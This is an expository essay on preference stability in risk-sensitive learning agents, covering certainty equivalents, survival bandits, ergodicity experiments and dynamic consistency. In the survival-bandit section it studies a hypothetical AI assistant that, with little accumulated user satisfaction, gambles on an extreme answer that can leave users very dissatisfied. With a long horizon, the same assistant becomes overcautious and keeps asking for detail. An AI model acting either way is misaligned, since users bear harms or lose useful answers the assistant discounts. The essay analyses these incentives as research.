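# Keeping preferences stable in learning agents whose attitude to risk depends on past rewards

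## What it means for such an agent to have stable preferences

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Textbook agents consider only the expected total, so they value a sure 50 and a one-in-twenty chance of 1,000 equally. A risk-sensitive agent also considers how widely the outcomes spread. In some risk-sensitive agents, the weight on spread depends on past rewards. For example, a string of losses might make the agent more cautious, or a string of wins might make it bolder. Economists, decision theorists and machine learning researchers have all asked whether such an agent still has one coherent set of preferences, and how a designer can ensure that it does.

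Suppose a trading program can bet on a coin flip that pays +12 on heads and −10 on tails. It accepts the bet after a winning morning but refuses the same bet after a losing one. Has its goal changed?

If an agent's attitude to risk changes with its past rewards, its goals may be changing too. Quite different agents would behave in exactly the same way, including some whose goals never change, so we need a few definitions to tell them apart.

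### Rewards, histories and goals

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment gives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, allow a policy to depend on everything that has happened so far. They show that if an agent maximises expected discounted reward (later rewards count for less), then under fairly mild conditions some fixed rule that depends only on the current state is optimal. Such an agent can ignore its reward history, the sequence of rewards it has received so far, without doing worse.

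Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a ranking of whole histories or, where chance plays a part, of probability distributions over histories. They conclude that maximising an expected sum of rewards can express such a ranking only if the ranking satisfies the four classical axioms of expected utility plus a fifth, which implies that putting the same experience in front of two futures never reverses their ranking.

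Risk-sensitive goals can violate that fifth axiom. In Bowling and colleagues' illustration, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. Its objective is the mean of the total minus a penalty on the variance. If the penalty is large enough (more than 2 per unit of variance when the odds are even), the best policy takes 0 after a 1 and 1 after a 0, so that the total is always 1. The agent's choice depends entirely on the reward it already has, but its ranking of whole histories never changes, so behaviour that varies with the reward history is not by itself evidence that the goal has changed.

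### One gamble, two answers

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a Rethink Priorities project on how AI systems that act for people should handle uncertainty, describes a risk-averse agent as one that disfavours bets with a high variance in outcomes, and a risk-seeking agent as one that tolerates a much higher risk of failure for a big enough upside. The project addresses these attitudes because they strongly influence which actions people take and approve of, so an agent with the wrong attitude will act against its user's wishes even if it has all the same goals.

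For measurement a narrower definition is handier: an agent's risk attitude is how it ranks a gamble against a sure amount, given what it believes about the odds. The certainty equivalent (CE) of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent values exactly as much as the gamble. The formula that researchers use most in this area comes from exponential utility, and it goes by the name "entropic":

CE = −(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θX)]

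Here X is the uncertain payoff, E takes the expectation, and θ is the risk coefficient. The formula turns each payoff into exp(−θX), averages the results, and converts the average back into units of reward. A positive θ makes the agent risk-averse, because exp(−θX) then grows quickly as payoffs get worse, and a negative θ makes it risk-seeking. As θ goes to zero, the certainty equivalent approaches the mean payoff. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) use the same formula in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, and warn that the sign convention for the coefficient differs between papers, so it is worth checking before comparing published values. They also prove that the amount of data an agent needs to learn a good policy from a fixed data set grows, in the worst case, exponentially with the size of the coefficient.

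When θ is small there is a useful shortcut, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz get from a Taylor expansion:

CE ≈ mean − (θ/2) × variance

The coin flip has a mean of 1, and each outcome lies 11 from the mean, so the variance is 121. An agent with θ = 0.005 values the flip at about 0.70 by both the shortcut and the exact formula. An agent with θ = 0.02 values it at about −0.20 by the exact formula and −0.21 by the shortcut. Refusing is worth 0, so the first agent accepts and the second refuses. The decision changes at a θ of roughly 0.0166.

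The shortcut can be badly wrong when the stakes are large relative to 1/θ. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz mention a lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing; most people would rather have its mean, 50, for certain. At θ = 0.005, the lottery's exact certainty equivalent is about 10, which is cautious but reasonable. The shortcut gives about −69, so an agent using it would pay to get rid of a lottery ticket that cannot lose money.

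### Three agents that refuse after a loss

Under the entropic formula, adding a constant to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by exactly that constant, a property Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call shift additivity. Whatever the trading program won or lost in the morning therefore shifts the value of all its afternoon options by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. With a fixed θ and a fixed view of the coin, the program would give the same answer after any morning, so the change in its answer must come from a change in θ or in its view of the coin.

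The change could be in the program's belief, meaning what it expects to happen, rather than its taste, meaning how it values what happens. In the formula, the probabilities inside E represent belief and θ represents taste. If θ stays at 0.005 but the program concludes from the losing morning that the coin lands heads only 46% of the time, the certainty equivalent drops to about −0.18 and the program refuses the bet. This would not normally be called a change of goal, and if the coin really is biased, the program is just learning.

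The program may instead have a fixed, non-exponential utility function over its total balance. Suppose the function is logarithmic. With 200 in the account, the flip leads to 212 or 190, which is as good as a sure 200.70. With 50 in the account, it leads to 62 or 40, which is as good as a sure 49.80. The gain of 0.70 and the loss of 0.20 are the same as before because of how local risk aversion varies with the balance. Its standard measure, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient (−u″/u′ for a utility function u), equals one over the balance when utility is logarithmic, so it is 0.005 at 200 and 0.02 at 50. The program's risk attitude therefore changes considerably with its balance, even though its ranking of final balances stays the same.

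The remaining possibility is that outcomes act on θ directly. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, has an example in which the agent carries a "confidence" between 0 and 1 and after each step replaces it with a weighted average of the old confidence and the latest state of the world, which is 1 if good and 0 if bad. The agent then applies the entropic formula with a coefficient that falls as confidence rises. Give the new state and the old confidence equal weight and start at 0.5, and one good outcome takes confidence to 0.75 while one bad outcome takes it to 0.25. A designer need only attach θ = 0.005 to the higher figure and θ = 0.02 to the lower one to reproduce the trading program. (Haskell reads the coefficient as an attitude to not knowing the true odds, and he stores it in what he calls the belief part of the agent's memory. On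 the narrower usage, where belief covers only the odds themselves, a moving θ is a change of taste.)

All three agents accept after the good morning and refuse after the bad one, at nearly the same prices. Haskell points out that observed behaviour may not be enough to establish whether a remembered fact affects choices through belief, taste, or both. We can therefore learn very little from a single refusal. It's more productive to ask which kind of stability the agent is supposed to have than whether "the goal" has changed.

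### Three demands that "stable" can make

Stable preferences can mean that the agent carries out its own plans. The plan it preferred at the start is still the one it prefers when the later steps come due, whatever has happened in between. This is called dynamic consistency, which Haskell describes as the agent always agreeing with its future self. It does not require a constant θ. An agent can expect to be more cautious after a loss and account for this through recursive valuation, working backwards and using at each step the values it will hold at the next one. Plans break when θ changes but the agent valued them as if it wouldn't. For example, the program decides in the morning, at θ = 0.005, to take the afternoon flip whatever happens before then, but loses and then refuses the flip at θ = 0.02.

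Another requirement is monotone valuation, which means that more reward, all else equal, never makes a prospect worse. The −69 lottery ticket violates this, and so does Bowling and colleagues' variance-penalised agent, which prefers a certain total of 1 to a prospect that yields either 1 or 2. This agent can also be dynamically inconsistent. Once it has received 1 by luck, there is no variance left to avoid, so if it evaluates its options afresh, it will take the second 1 after all. The exact entropic formula is always monotone for a single gamble.

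The third demand concerns learning. A learning agent keeps revising the parameters behind its valuations, and its designer will usually want some rankings to stay the same after each revision. An order-preserving update is a learning step that leaves a stated set of rankings unchanged.

A training step meant to teach a model a preference sometimes lowers the score of the preferred response or raises the score of the rejected one. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, observed both effects in six Llama language models trained with Direct Preference Optimization, a method that uses pairs of responses of which people preferred one. Under mild assumptions, they proved a weaker guarantee that if training adds one clear comparison with a tiny weight and settles at the nearby optimum, the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score doesn't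 decrease.

*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) reports that most deployed algorithms of this type lack the stronger guarantee, and shows how the failure arises in a very simple linear model. Suppose each option's score is a single learned weight times a feature of the option, and the feature is 1 for option a, 2 for option b and 0 for option c. At a weight of 0.1, the scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0. If the model is then trained to rank a above b, the weight has to become negative. At −0.1, the scores are −0.1, −0.2 and 0. The model now ranks a above b, but a has also fallen below c, even though the training comparison didn't involve c.

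These two papers are about comparison data for language models, not risk. But the same arithmetic applies to an agent that stores its valuation of gambles in shared parameters, where c could be "refuse the flip".

The demands are separate. The program that resolves in the morning to take the afternoon flip, and then backs out, uses a monotone valuation at every moment but fails dynamic consistency. An agent that grows more cautious after gains can do the reverse. Suppose it has θ = 0.005 if it has just received nothing and θ = 0.02 if it has just received 0.5, and it values everything recursively, so it keeps its plans. If it is offered the flip next, receiving nothing is worth 0.70 to it, because it will take the flip, while receiving 0.5 is worth only 0.5, because it will refuse, so it would rather receive nothing. (Haskell's axiom on consumption does not rule this out, since it compares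 a higher and a lower amount only where the value of everything afterwards is the same.) Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, found that among the standard models in economics, risk-sensitive preferences are both recursive and monotone, but several other recursive models are not monotone. An agent can also satisfy both of these demands between updates and still lose a ranking it was supposed to keep the next time it learns something. An agent that never learns keeps all its rankings but may still abandon every plan it makes.

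### An order of work

The first step in building or judging such an agent is to diagnose why it refuses a prospect. A refusal caused by a revised belief needs no repair, and preventing it would stop the agent from learning about coins. The second step is to test whether the agent would still follow its plans after seeing their outcomes, because a change in risk attitude may be harmless if the valuation already accounts for it. If the agent would abandon its plans, the valuation needs repair: the agent has to keep track of whatever part of its past its preferences depend on, and more reward must never lower a prospect's value. Protecting the agent's rankings during learning comes next, since there is little point in preserving incoherent ones. The whole agent then needs testing again with learning switched on, because one update can undo all the earlier work.

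## Find out why the risk attitude moves

When an agent starts refusing gambles it used to accept, the change has four possible causes. The agent's circumstances may have changed while its goal stayed the same. Its beliefs about the odds or its taste for risk may have changed. Or the learning process may have left it with a faulty estimate of a gamble's value, for example because it tried a good gamble twice, lost both times and never tried again.

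Only a change of taste directly threatens the agent's goal. An agent with a faulty estimate pursues its goal badly, which is a serious defect, but the repair belongs in its learning. If a designer adjusts its risk coefficient instead, the estimate stays wrong and the coefficient becomes wrong too. Revised beliefs and changed circumstances need no repair. It makes sense to check for changed circumstances first, because they can produce very large swings in behaviour.

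### A target of 10

Suppose an agent must finish with a total of at least 10 and has one round left. It can take a sure +2 or a gamble with equal chances of +5 and −1. Both options have a mean of 2, so an agent that cared only about the expected total would be indifferent between them.

When the agent has 8, it takes the sure amount, because that brings the total to exactly 10, while the gamble leads to 13 or 7 and fails half the time. When it has 5, it has to gamble, because the sure amount leads to 7 and certain failure, while the gamble leads to 10 or 4.

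By the certainty-equivalent measure, this agent is risk-averse at 8 and risk-seeking at 5. But both choices follow from a single utility function, which assigns 1 to any total of 10 or more and 0 to any lower total. At whole-number totals, the agent gambles at 5, 6 and 7 and plays safe at 8, 9 and 10. It is indifferent below 5, because it cannot reach 10, and above 10, because it cannot end up with less than 10.

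The agent's choice depends on the number of rounds left as well as its stock. With 6 in hand and two rounds to go, the agent plays safe because two sure payments reach the target. With the same stock and only one round to go, it gambles. Someone who recorded only the agent's stock and choices would see no reason for the change.

Biologists met this pattern in animals. A small bird has to store enough energy by dusk to survive the night. If its expected intake exceeds what it needs, it should choose the steadier of two food sources with the same mean, and if its expected intake falls short, it should choose the more variable one. This is the energy-budget rule. The reasoning is short if intake is roughly normal, with mean m and standard deviation s, and the bird needs R:

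chance of surviving = Φ((m − R)/s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises with its argument. If R = 10, a bird that expects 12 survives with probability 84% when s is 2 and 69% when s is 4, so it should avoid spread. A bird that expects 8 should seek spread, because its chance of survival rises from 16% to 31% when s increases from 2 to 4.

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1980 foraging experiment by Caraco, Martindale and Whittam, and later work on thirst in monkeys and hunger in people, as evidence that risk preferences depend on bodily state. That evidence doesn't settle whether hunger changes the animal's taste for risk or only its circumstances. The energy-budget rule shows that a change in circumstances would be enough to change the animal's choices.

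### When running out ends the game

An artificial agent can end up in the bird's position without anyone giving it a target. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies a "survival bandit", in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random payoffs. Each payoff goes into the agent's budget, and the game stops for good if the budget reaches zero. The agent maximises its expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds, and its objective has no term for risk.

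The stopping rule has two opposing effects on this agent's willingness to take risks. An agent with 10 left cannot lose more than 10, so a loss of 100 counts as a loss of only 10. This limited liability favours gambling. But an agent that goes broke also forfeits everything it could have earned later, which favours safety.

The running example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. A very dissatisfied user is worth −100, a dissatisfied user −20, a neutral user +1 and a satisfied user +10. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral. It can give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise dissatisfies them, for a mean of 7. It can also give an extremely detailed answer, which satisfies the user 95% of the time and otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied, for a mean of 4.5. When the budget is large,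 the moderate answer is best. With a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant counts no loss beyond 10, so the three options are worth 1, 8 and 9, and it gives the extremely detailed answer.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour depends on budget and horizon in the following way. If the budget is large enough to absorb the worst possible run of losses, the agent simply picks the action with the highest mean, and the budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches. If the budget is low and many rounds remain, the agent tends to pick whatever is most likely to keep it in the game. A sufficient condition for this is

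β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min) / v_max

where β is the safest action's advantage in the probability of surviving the next step, ε is the immediate reward that the agent gives up by choosing it, and v_max and v_min are the most and the least that the remaining rounds can be worth, depending on the budget. Over a long horizon v_max becomes large, and the gap between v_max and v_min usually grows more slowly, so even a small gain in survival is worth paying for. If the budget is low and the end is near, the agent goes for the best upside and ignores how bad the downside is. (They call this "risk-seeking", and they note that it is not quite the standard notion, which concerns the shape of a utility function.)

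In a simpler game, the agent has 1 in hand and chooses between a sure +1 and an even gamble of +10 or −10. The gamble would average zero if the agent could lose the full 10, but it can lose only the 1 it has. In the last round the gamble is therefore worth half of 10 minus half of 1, or 4.5, and the agent takes it. With ten rounds to play, the agent takes the sure +1.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also put this game to five language models, as an illustration and not a statistical test. With three rounds to play and no limit on thinking, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) gambled. With ten rounds, they took the sure coin. These models are old by now, and I would not put much weight on single answers. But the same three models also switched to the sure coin in the three-round game when the prompt told them to answer quickly, so the amount of computation alone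 can change an apparent risk attitude. In its working for ten rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro also subtracted the full 10 for a loss in the last round whatever the player held, whereas in its working for three rounds a loss could not take the player's holdings below zero. Both answers match the theory, but the model did not use the same valuation to reach them.

### Stable, but not what the principal wants

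The assistant that gives the extreme answer has perfectly stable preferences, but they are not those of its principal, the person it acts for. The game ends for the assistant when the user walks away. If the principal has to bear the full loss from a −100 outcome, though, the moderate answer is still better, by 7 to 4.5.

A bigger penalty doesn't help, because the assistant already treats −100 as −10 and would treat −1,000 the same way. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the principal can instead raise the reward for outcomes that only a safer action produces. In the example, a bonus of just over 8 for a neutral user makes asking for more detail the best option. Their guarantee requires a safe action that shares no possible outcome with the harmful one. The moderate answer doesn't qualify, because it and the extreme answer can both satisfy the user. They conclude that without the option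 of asking for detail, no change to the rewards could rule out the extreme answer at low budgets. That isn't strictly true, because at a budget of 10 in the last round, any positive reward for a dissatisfied user makes the moderate answer better. But this would be a poor fix, since it rewards the assistant for leaving users dissatisfied.

The other remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead. The number of extra rounds it must consider before it prefers a safer action is roughly proportional to the value at stake divided by the safer action's survival advantage. In one example, the agent gives up the risky action at a horizon between 100 and 200 rounds. The drawback is excessive caution. An assistant with little accumulated satisfaction and a long conversation ahead will keep asking for more detail, earning 1 per round when it could average 7.

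These results all assume a single resource, known odds and an agent that optimises perfectly. A learning agent can only estimate the odds and optimises imperfectly, so the results indicate which circumstances to check, but not exactly where its behaviour will switch.

### Two utility functions and perhaps one aim

People seem to change their attitude to risk when the rules by which wealth grows change, and some researchers argue that their underlying aim stays the same. Suppose a coin flip raises your wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Each flip multiplies wealth by 1.05 on average, but only because a few people win very large amounts. One head and one tail turn 100 into 90, and over many flips nearly everyone's wealth shrinks by about 5% per flip. When gains and losses multiply wealth, an agent's wealth grows fastest in the long run if the agent maximises the expected logarithm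 of its wealth. When they are fixed amounts added to or taken from wealth, it grows fastest if the agent maximises expected wealth. So an agent that always wants the fastest growth should look risk-averse when gains and losses are multiplicative and risk-neutral when they are additive.

Meder and colleagues tested this on 18 people over two days. Participants started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) and watched, in a brain scanner, how each of nine images changed their money. On one day the images added or subtracted up to 428 kroner, and on the other they multiplied wealth by factors from about a half to about two. Participants then made 312 choices per day between pairs of images, knowing that each image in the chosen pair had an even chance of being the outcome. They didn't see the outcomes while choosing, and ten randomly drawn outcomes counted at the end of the day.

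The analysis used a family of utility functions with one parameter, η:

u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η), or ln x when η = 1

Utility is linear at η = 0, and the local risk coefficient at wealth x is η/x. The growth theory predicts that η will be 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values of η were 0.15 and 1.15, respectively, and the average shift was 1.001 (95% interval 0.83 to 1.17). Meder and colleagues interpret this shift as "a stable preference for growing wealth over time", not as unstable preferences.

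Critics objected that participants had to guess their current wealth, that they may have anticipated different levels of wealth on the two days, and that the experimenters' limits on wealth affected the days differently. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, attribute these criticisms to Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) and to Ford and Kay (2022). They designed a preregistered replication to address the criticisms. In the replication, participants could always see their wealth, every choice changed it immediately, and the learning phase had no limits on wealth.

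One possible gamble with the images in the replication multiplies wealth by 2.164 or 0.427. Its mean factor is about 1.30, but getting each outcome once turns 1,000 into 924. Another multiplies wealth by 1.184 or 1.006. Its mean factor is lower, at about 1.10, but getting each outcome once turns 1,000 into 1,191. Linear utility favours the first gamble and logarithmic utility favours the second.

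All 58 participants in the analysis were more risk-averse in the multiplicative session. The group estimate of risk aversion was 1.06 in that session and 0.10 in the other, even though the sessions could be as little as ten minutes apart. People who were more cautious in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other (a correlation of 0.44). Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) also compared the two kinds of gamble in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, but according to Skjold and colleagues, they found the increase in risk aversion only among people who had to decide under time pressure.

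The shift itself is fairly well established, at least in this kind of task, but it is harder to say whether one aim explains it. Collins points out in the blog post *risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* that someone with logarithmic utility and someone who maximises growth make the same choices when gambles are multiplicative, so only the additive sessions can distinguish them. In the preprint of the 2021 paper, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019) looked separately at the 25 choices per day on which linear and logarithmic utility disagree. Participants took the logarithmic option 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% of the time on the additive day. If they had switched to linear utility, the second figure should have been well below half. The estimate of η from all the choices is closer to what the theory predicts, and the replication's additive estimate is closer still,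 with an interval that includes zero.

Skjold and colleagues compare growth maximisation with what they acknowledge is a specific interpretation of expected utility theory, in which a person has the same value of η in both sessions and applies it to one gamble at a time. The comparison doesn't rule out a person who has a fixed utility function over their final payout and looks ahead across the whole series of gambles.

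For a designer, the experiments mainly show how easy it is to wrongly infer that preferences have changed. Anyone who fitted η to each session separately would conclude that every participant had acquired new preferences between sessions, but a single rule about growth predicts nearly the same values. The experiments are not evidence that past rewards change people's risk attitudes. Meder and colleagues hid the outcomes to stop earlier results from biasing later choices, and in the replication, differences in luck between the sessions did not explain the shift.

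### Vary the past and nothing else

To find out whether an agent's reward history itself affects its attitude to risk, a tester has to hold the stock, the horizon and the odds fixed and change only the history. A neat way to do this is to reorder the same outcomes.

Suppose two copies of the trading program each take its flip of +12 or −10 four times. One wins twice and then loses twice, and the other loses twice and then wins twice, so both are up 4. If the program has logarithmic utility over its balance, both copies make the same choice about the next flip. They also make the same choice if the program estimates the coin's bias by counting heads, because each has seen two heads in four flips. But if the program uses the "confidence" from Haskell's example, which starts at 0.5 and depends most on the latest outcomes, the first copy ends at about 0.22 and the second at about 0.78. With the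 risk coefficients that reproduced the trading program earlier, the first copy refuses the next flip and the second accepts it.

The procedure, leaving the full test protocols for later, goes like this:

1. Freeze the agent's learned parameters and make two copies. Give them pasts that contain the same outcomes in a different order, and check that they end with the same stock, the same number of rounds left and the same stated odds. Keep the amount of computation the same as well.
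2. Offer both copies the same gamble against a range of sure amounts, and record the certainty equivalents.
3. Measure belief separately. Offer a prize if the coin lands heads, or the same prize with a known probability p, and find the p at which the agent is indifferent. Both bets pay the same two amounts, so an expected-utility agent's dislike of spread has no effect on the answer.
4. Repeat the whole test with learning switched on.

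If the certainty equivalents differ while the measured beliefs agree, taste is the likely cause. If the beliefs differ too, they may explain the change, and the tester can calculate whether they explain all of it. If the difference appears only with learning switched on, it probably comes from the learning process. For example, a program that starts with an estimate of 0 for the flip and moves it halfway towards each new payoff ends at −5.25 after the pair of losses and at about +7.1 after the pair of wins. It will refuse the flip after the losses and accept it after the wins, as the program with the moving confidence does, but it has no taste for or against risk.

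If the agent's choices don't change, the original change probably came from circumstances, or from evidence that the reordering held constant. The gamble may also have been too easy to show a change in risk attitude. Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, simulated agents with different utility functions and found that they become harder to tell apart as they get richer, because at high enough wealth they all make the same decisions. Similarly, the target-of-10 agent's choices below 5 or above 10 give no information about its risk attitude. The stakes should therefore be close to the point where the agent would switch.

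Even a careful test does not separate all the causes. If the agent dislikes not knowing the odds, it will accept a lower p in step 3, which looks the same as pessimism about the coin. If its beliefs and valuations share parameters, one cannot be frozen without the other. Separating these causes requires a formal account of what each part of the agent's memory does.

The procedure also cannot show that a goal has changed. It can rule out a fixed goal that depends only on the final total, but a goal can also depend on the order of events. An agent told never to lose three times in a row should refuse the flip after two losses but may accept it after two wins, even with the same balance and beliefs. Its choices would change in every version of the test, even though its goal would still be the one its designer intended.

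## Test whether plans survive their own outcomes

If the checks above show that losses raise an agent's risk coefficient, a tester then has to compare what the agent plans before an outcome with what it does afterwards. Whether the change is harmful depends on whether the agent still carries out its plans.

### A plan that fails after a loss

In a hypothetical example, the trading program must first take a fair coin flip that pays +10 or −10. It may then take its usual flip of +12 or −10 on a second fair coin. Its θ starts at 0.005, stays there after a win and rises to 0.02 after a loss. The program's model correctly treats both coins as fair, so losing the first flip gives it no information about the second coin.

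At the start, the program values each plan by applying the entropic formula, with θ = 0.005, to the total reward from both coins.

| When to accept the flip | Possible totals | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 22, 2, 0 or −20 (25% each) | 0.448 |
| Only after a loss | 10 (50%), 2 or −20 (25% each) | 0.116 |
| Only after a win | 22 or 0 (25% each), −10 (50%) | 0.081 |
| Never | 10 or −10 (50% each) | −0.250 |

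The program therefore plans to accept the flip whether it wins or loses the first coin. If it wins, it accepts as planned. If it loses, its θ rises to 0.02, it now values the flip at −0.20, and it refuses. It therefore accepts only after a win, a policy it valued at 0.081 when it made the plan.

The difference is about 0.367. A program that predicted its own refusal would pay up to this amount at the start for a commitment that holds it to its earlier plan. This is a little more than half of the 0.70 that the flip is worth at θ = 0.005, because the commitment matters only after a loss, which happens half the time, and a risk-averse agent gives that half some extra weight.

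A program that doesn't foresee its refusal can lose money for certain. Suppose the flip after a loss is available only as a binding contract, which a trader sells in advance for 0.36. The program buys it because, at the start, it values the contract at 0.367. If the first coin comes up a loss, the contract obliges the program to take a gamble that it now values at −0.20, so it pays the trader another 0.19 to cancel. The program ends up 0.36 poorer after a win, and 0.55 poorer after a loss, than it would have been without the trader. Economists call a set of trades like this a Dutch book.

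The size of the change in θ is a poor guide to the damage. Any rise past about 0.0166 produces the same refusal and the same commitment price, because the program can only accept or refuse the flip. If it could choose its stake, a 10% rise in θ after a loss would make it cut the stake from about 1.66 flips to 1.51. Judged at the original θ, this cut would lose about 0.007, or less than 1% of the gamble's value. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) report a similar result for people who divide their wealth between spending and investment, where reasonable departures from the conditions that guarantee consistency can cause surprisingly small inconsistencies.

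### The formal condition

To state the condition exactly, write ≻₀ for the agent's ranking at the start and ≻ₕ for its ranking after a history h. Let C be a probability distribution over whole histories in which h has some chance of occurring. C[h→A] is the same distribution, except that whenever h occurs, A follows. The agent is dynamically consistent if, for every h, A, B and C of this kind,

A ≻ₕ B if and only if C[h→A] ≻₀ C[h→B]

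and if the same holds between any later point and the points that can follow it. In the example, h is the loss, A is taking the flip and B is refusing it. The right-hand side holds, since 0.448 is more than 0.081, but the left-hand side fails.

Bowling and colleagues propose a closely related axiom, Sequential Consistency, for an agent with a single ranking of distributions over histories:

h·A ≻ h·B if and only if C[h→A] ≻ C[h→B]

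Here h·A means that h happens for certain and A follows. Whatever was best after a merely possible history must still be best once that history is a fact. (The axiom as they write it covers every h and C, but it needs the proviso that h can occur under C. Otherwise both replacements leave C unchanged, and neither can be better than the other.)

The axiom allows an agent's choices to depend on its past. The agent with a target of 10, for example, satisfies it. The axiom forbids choices that depend on things that might have happened but didn't.

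Sequential Consistency follows from the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that if an agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the alternative is the same in both cases. Bowling and colleagues think one may reasonably reject independence, but that Sequential Consistency is much harder to reject. They point out, though, that constrained MDPs violate it. In these MDPs, an agent maximises expected reward while keeping some expected cost within a limit.

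An agent may have to abandon its plan even though neither its limit on accidents nor its attitude to risk has changed. Suppose an agent must keep its expected number of accidents at or below 0.25, and a fair coin decides whether it has anything to do. If the coin lands tails, the agent can take a certain reward of 1 or choose an option that gives a reward of 4 but causes an accident half the time. Before the toss, planning to choose the risky option adds 0.25 expected accidents, which is within the limit. After tails, the same option adds 0.5, so an agent that applies the limit again at that point has to abandon its plan.

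### One surviving plan is not enough

The formal condition applies to a system of preferences, meaning how the agent ranks every pair of options after every history. A single policy can survive its own outcomes even when the agent's system of preferences is inconsistent.

If the second flip paid +20 or −10, for example, the trading program would value it at about 2.8 even at θ = 0.02. It would accept after a loss, as planned, and a tester would not notice that its risk attitude had changed. With the possible loss held at 10, the program breaks its plan only if the possible gain is between about 10.53 and 12.51. If the gain is smaller, the program never planned to accept, and if it is larger, the program accepts at either θ. A tester who offers only a few generous gambles and a few poor ones will therefore see no broken plans.

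Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, studied consumers whose tastes change over time. They found conditions under which a consumer never revises the plan and a utility function with unchanging tastes would produce the same plan. They call such a plan "effectively consistent". This result helps a designer only if the agent will stay in an environment where those conditions hold.

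A policy can also survive when the agent's rankings change. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) defines a policy as optimal if no other policy does better from any history that can arise, judged by one fixed ranking. In one example, an agent wants to avoid an unacceptable event. If the event is impossible, the agent maximises expected utility, but if the event has any chance of occurring, the agent cares only about minimising that chance.

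Suppose a coin flip sends this agent either to a branch with a small, unavoidable risk of the event or to a safe branch where it chooses between 1 and 2. Before the flip, the agent is indifferent between planning to take 1 and planning to take 2, because neither affects the risk. Once it reaches the safe branch, it strictly prefers 2. This change in ranking violates Sequential Consistency, but the policy of taking 2 was optimal before the flip and remains optimal afterwards. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that goals of this type can have optimal policies even though no reward function expresses them.

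### Whether consistency requires expected utility

With a fixed θ, the entropic agent maximises expected exponential utility and carries out its plans. The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that any agent whose behaviour is consistent in this way must maximise some expected utility. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) builds on that work.

Hammond's argument starts with an agent that prefers A to B. The agent faces a decision tree in which chance leads with probability p to a choice between A and B, and otherwise to C. Hammond assumes that the agent behaves at a choice point as it would if the whole problem began there, so it picks A. The outcome is A with probability p and C otherwise. Now suppose the agent instead chooses at the very start between "A with probability p, otherwise C" and "B with probability p, otherwise C". The available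 consequences are the same, and Hammond assumes that only consequences matter, whatever the shape of the tree, so the agent must again choose the mixture containing A. This is the independence axiom, and adding a continuity assumption gives expected utility.

Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, quotes Hammond's opening remark that it is "an almost unquestioned hypothesis" that acts are valued by their consequences. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond concedes that his 1988 work did not deal satisfactorily with events of probability zero, and he extends it to cover them.

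The best-known reply is from Mark Machina. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports his objection that Hammond's consequentialism is essentially a dynamic version of the separability that people with other preferences already reject. On this view, if someone's attitude to one branch of a gamble depends on what the other branches contain, those branches should still matter after chance has ruled them out, because the person has still borne the risk. Machina sets out this position in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989).

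An agent that ranks gambles in a way that violates independence cannot always carry out its plans while ignoring whatever can no longer happen. Hammond rejects such rankings, while Machina accepts them and rejects the premise that an agent should ignore what can no longer happen.

On Machina's view, the agent derives its later preferences from its original ones, taking into account the risks it has borne. *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility* notes that its plans and choices then always coincide. In the notation above, the formal condition becomes the definition of ≻ₕ: the agent prefers A to B after h exactly when it originally ranked the whole plan containing A above the one containing B. The same paper discusses Karni and Safra, whose agent instead applies one preference function both before and after chance moves, and so carries out its plans only under certain restrictions.

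Machina's rule can make an agent give up a certain reward because of an event that did not occur. The variance-penalised agent from the first section does this when it keeps its plan after a lucky reward of 1 and turns down a second 1. Sequential Consistency forbids this, so anyone who accepts that axiom is not only asking agents to keep their plans but also siding with Hammond on the disputed premise.

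Several later authors think that Machina's position is at least coherent. Etchart (2002) argues that the step from consistency to independence relies on unstated assumptions that an agent may legitimately drop. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) examines whether an agent's attitude to risk is part of what it wants or only a way of getting good outcomes. If it is part of what the agent wants, sometimes ending up with less of everything else does not show that the agent is irrational.

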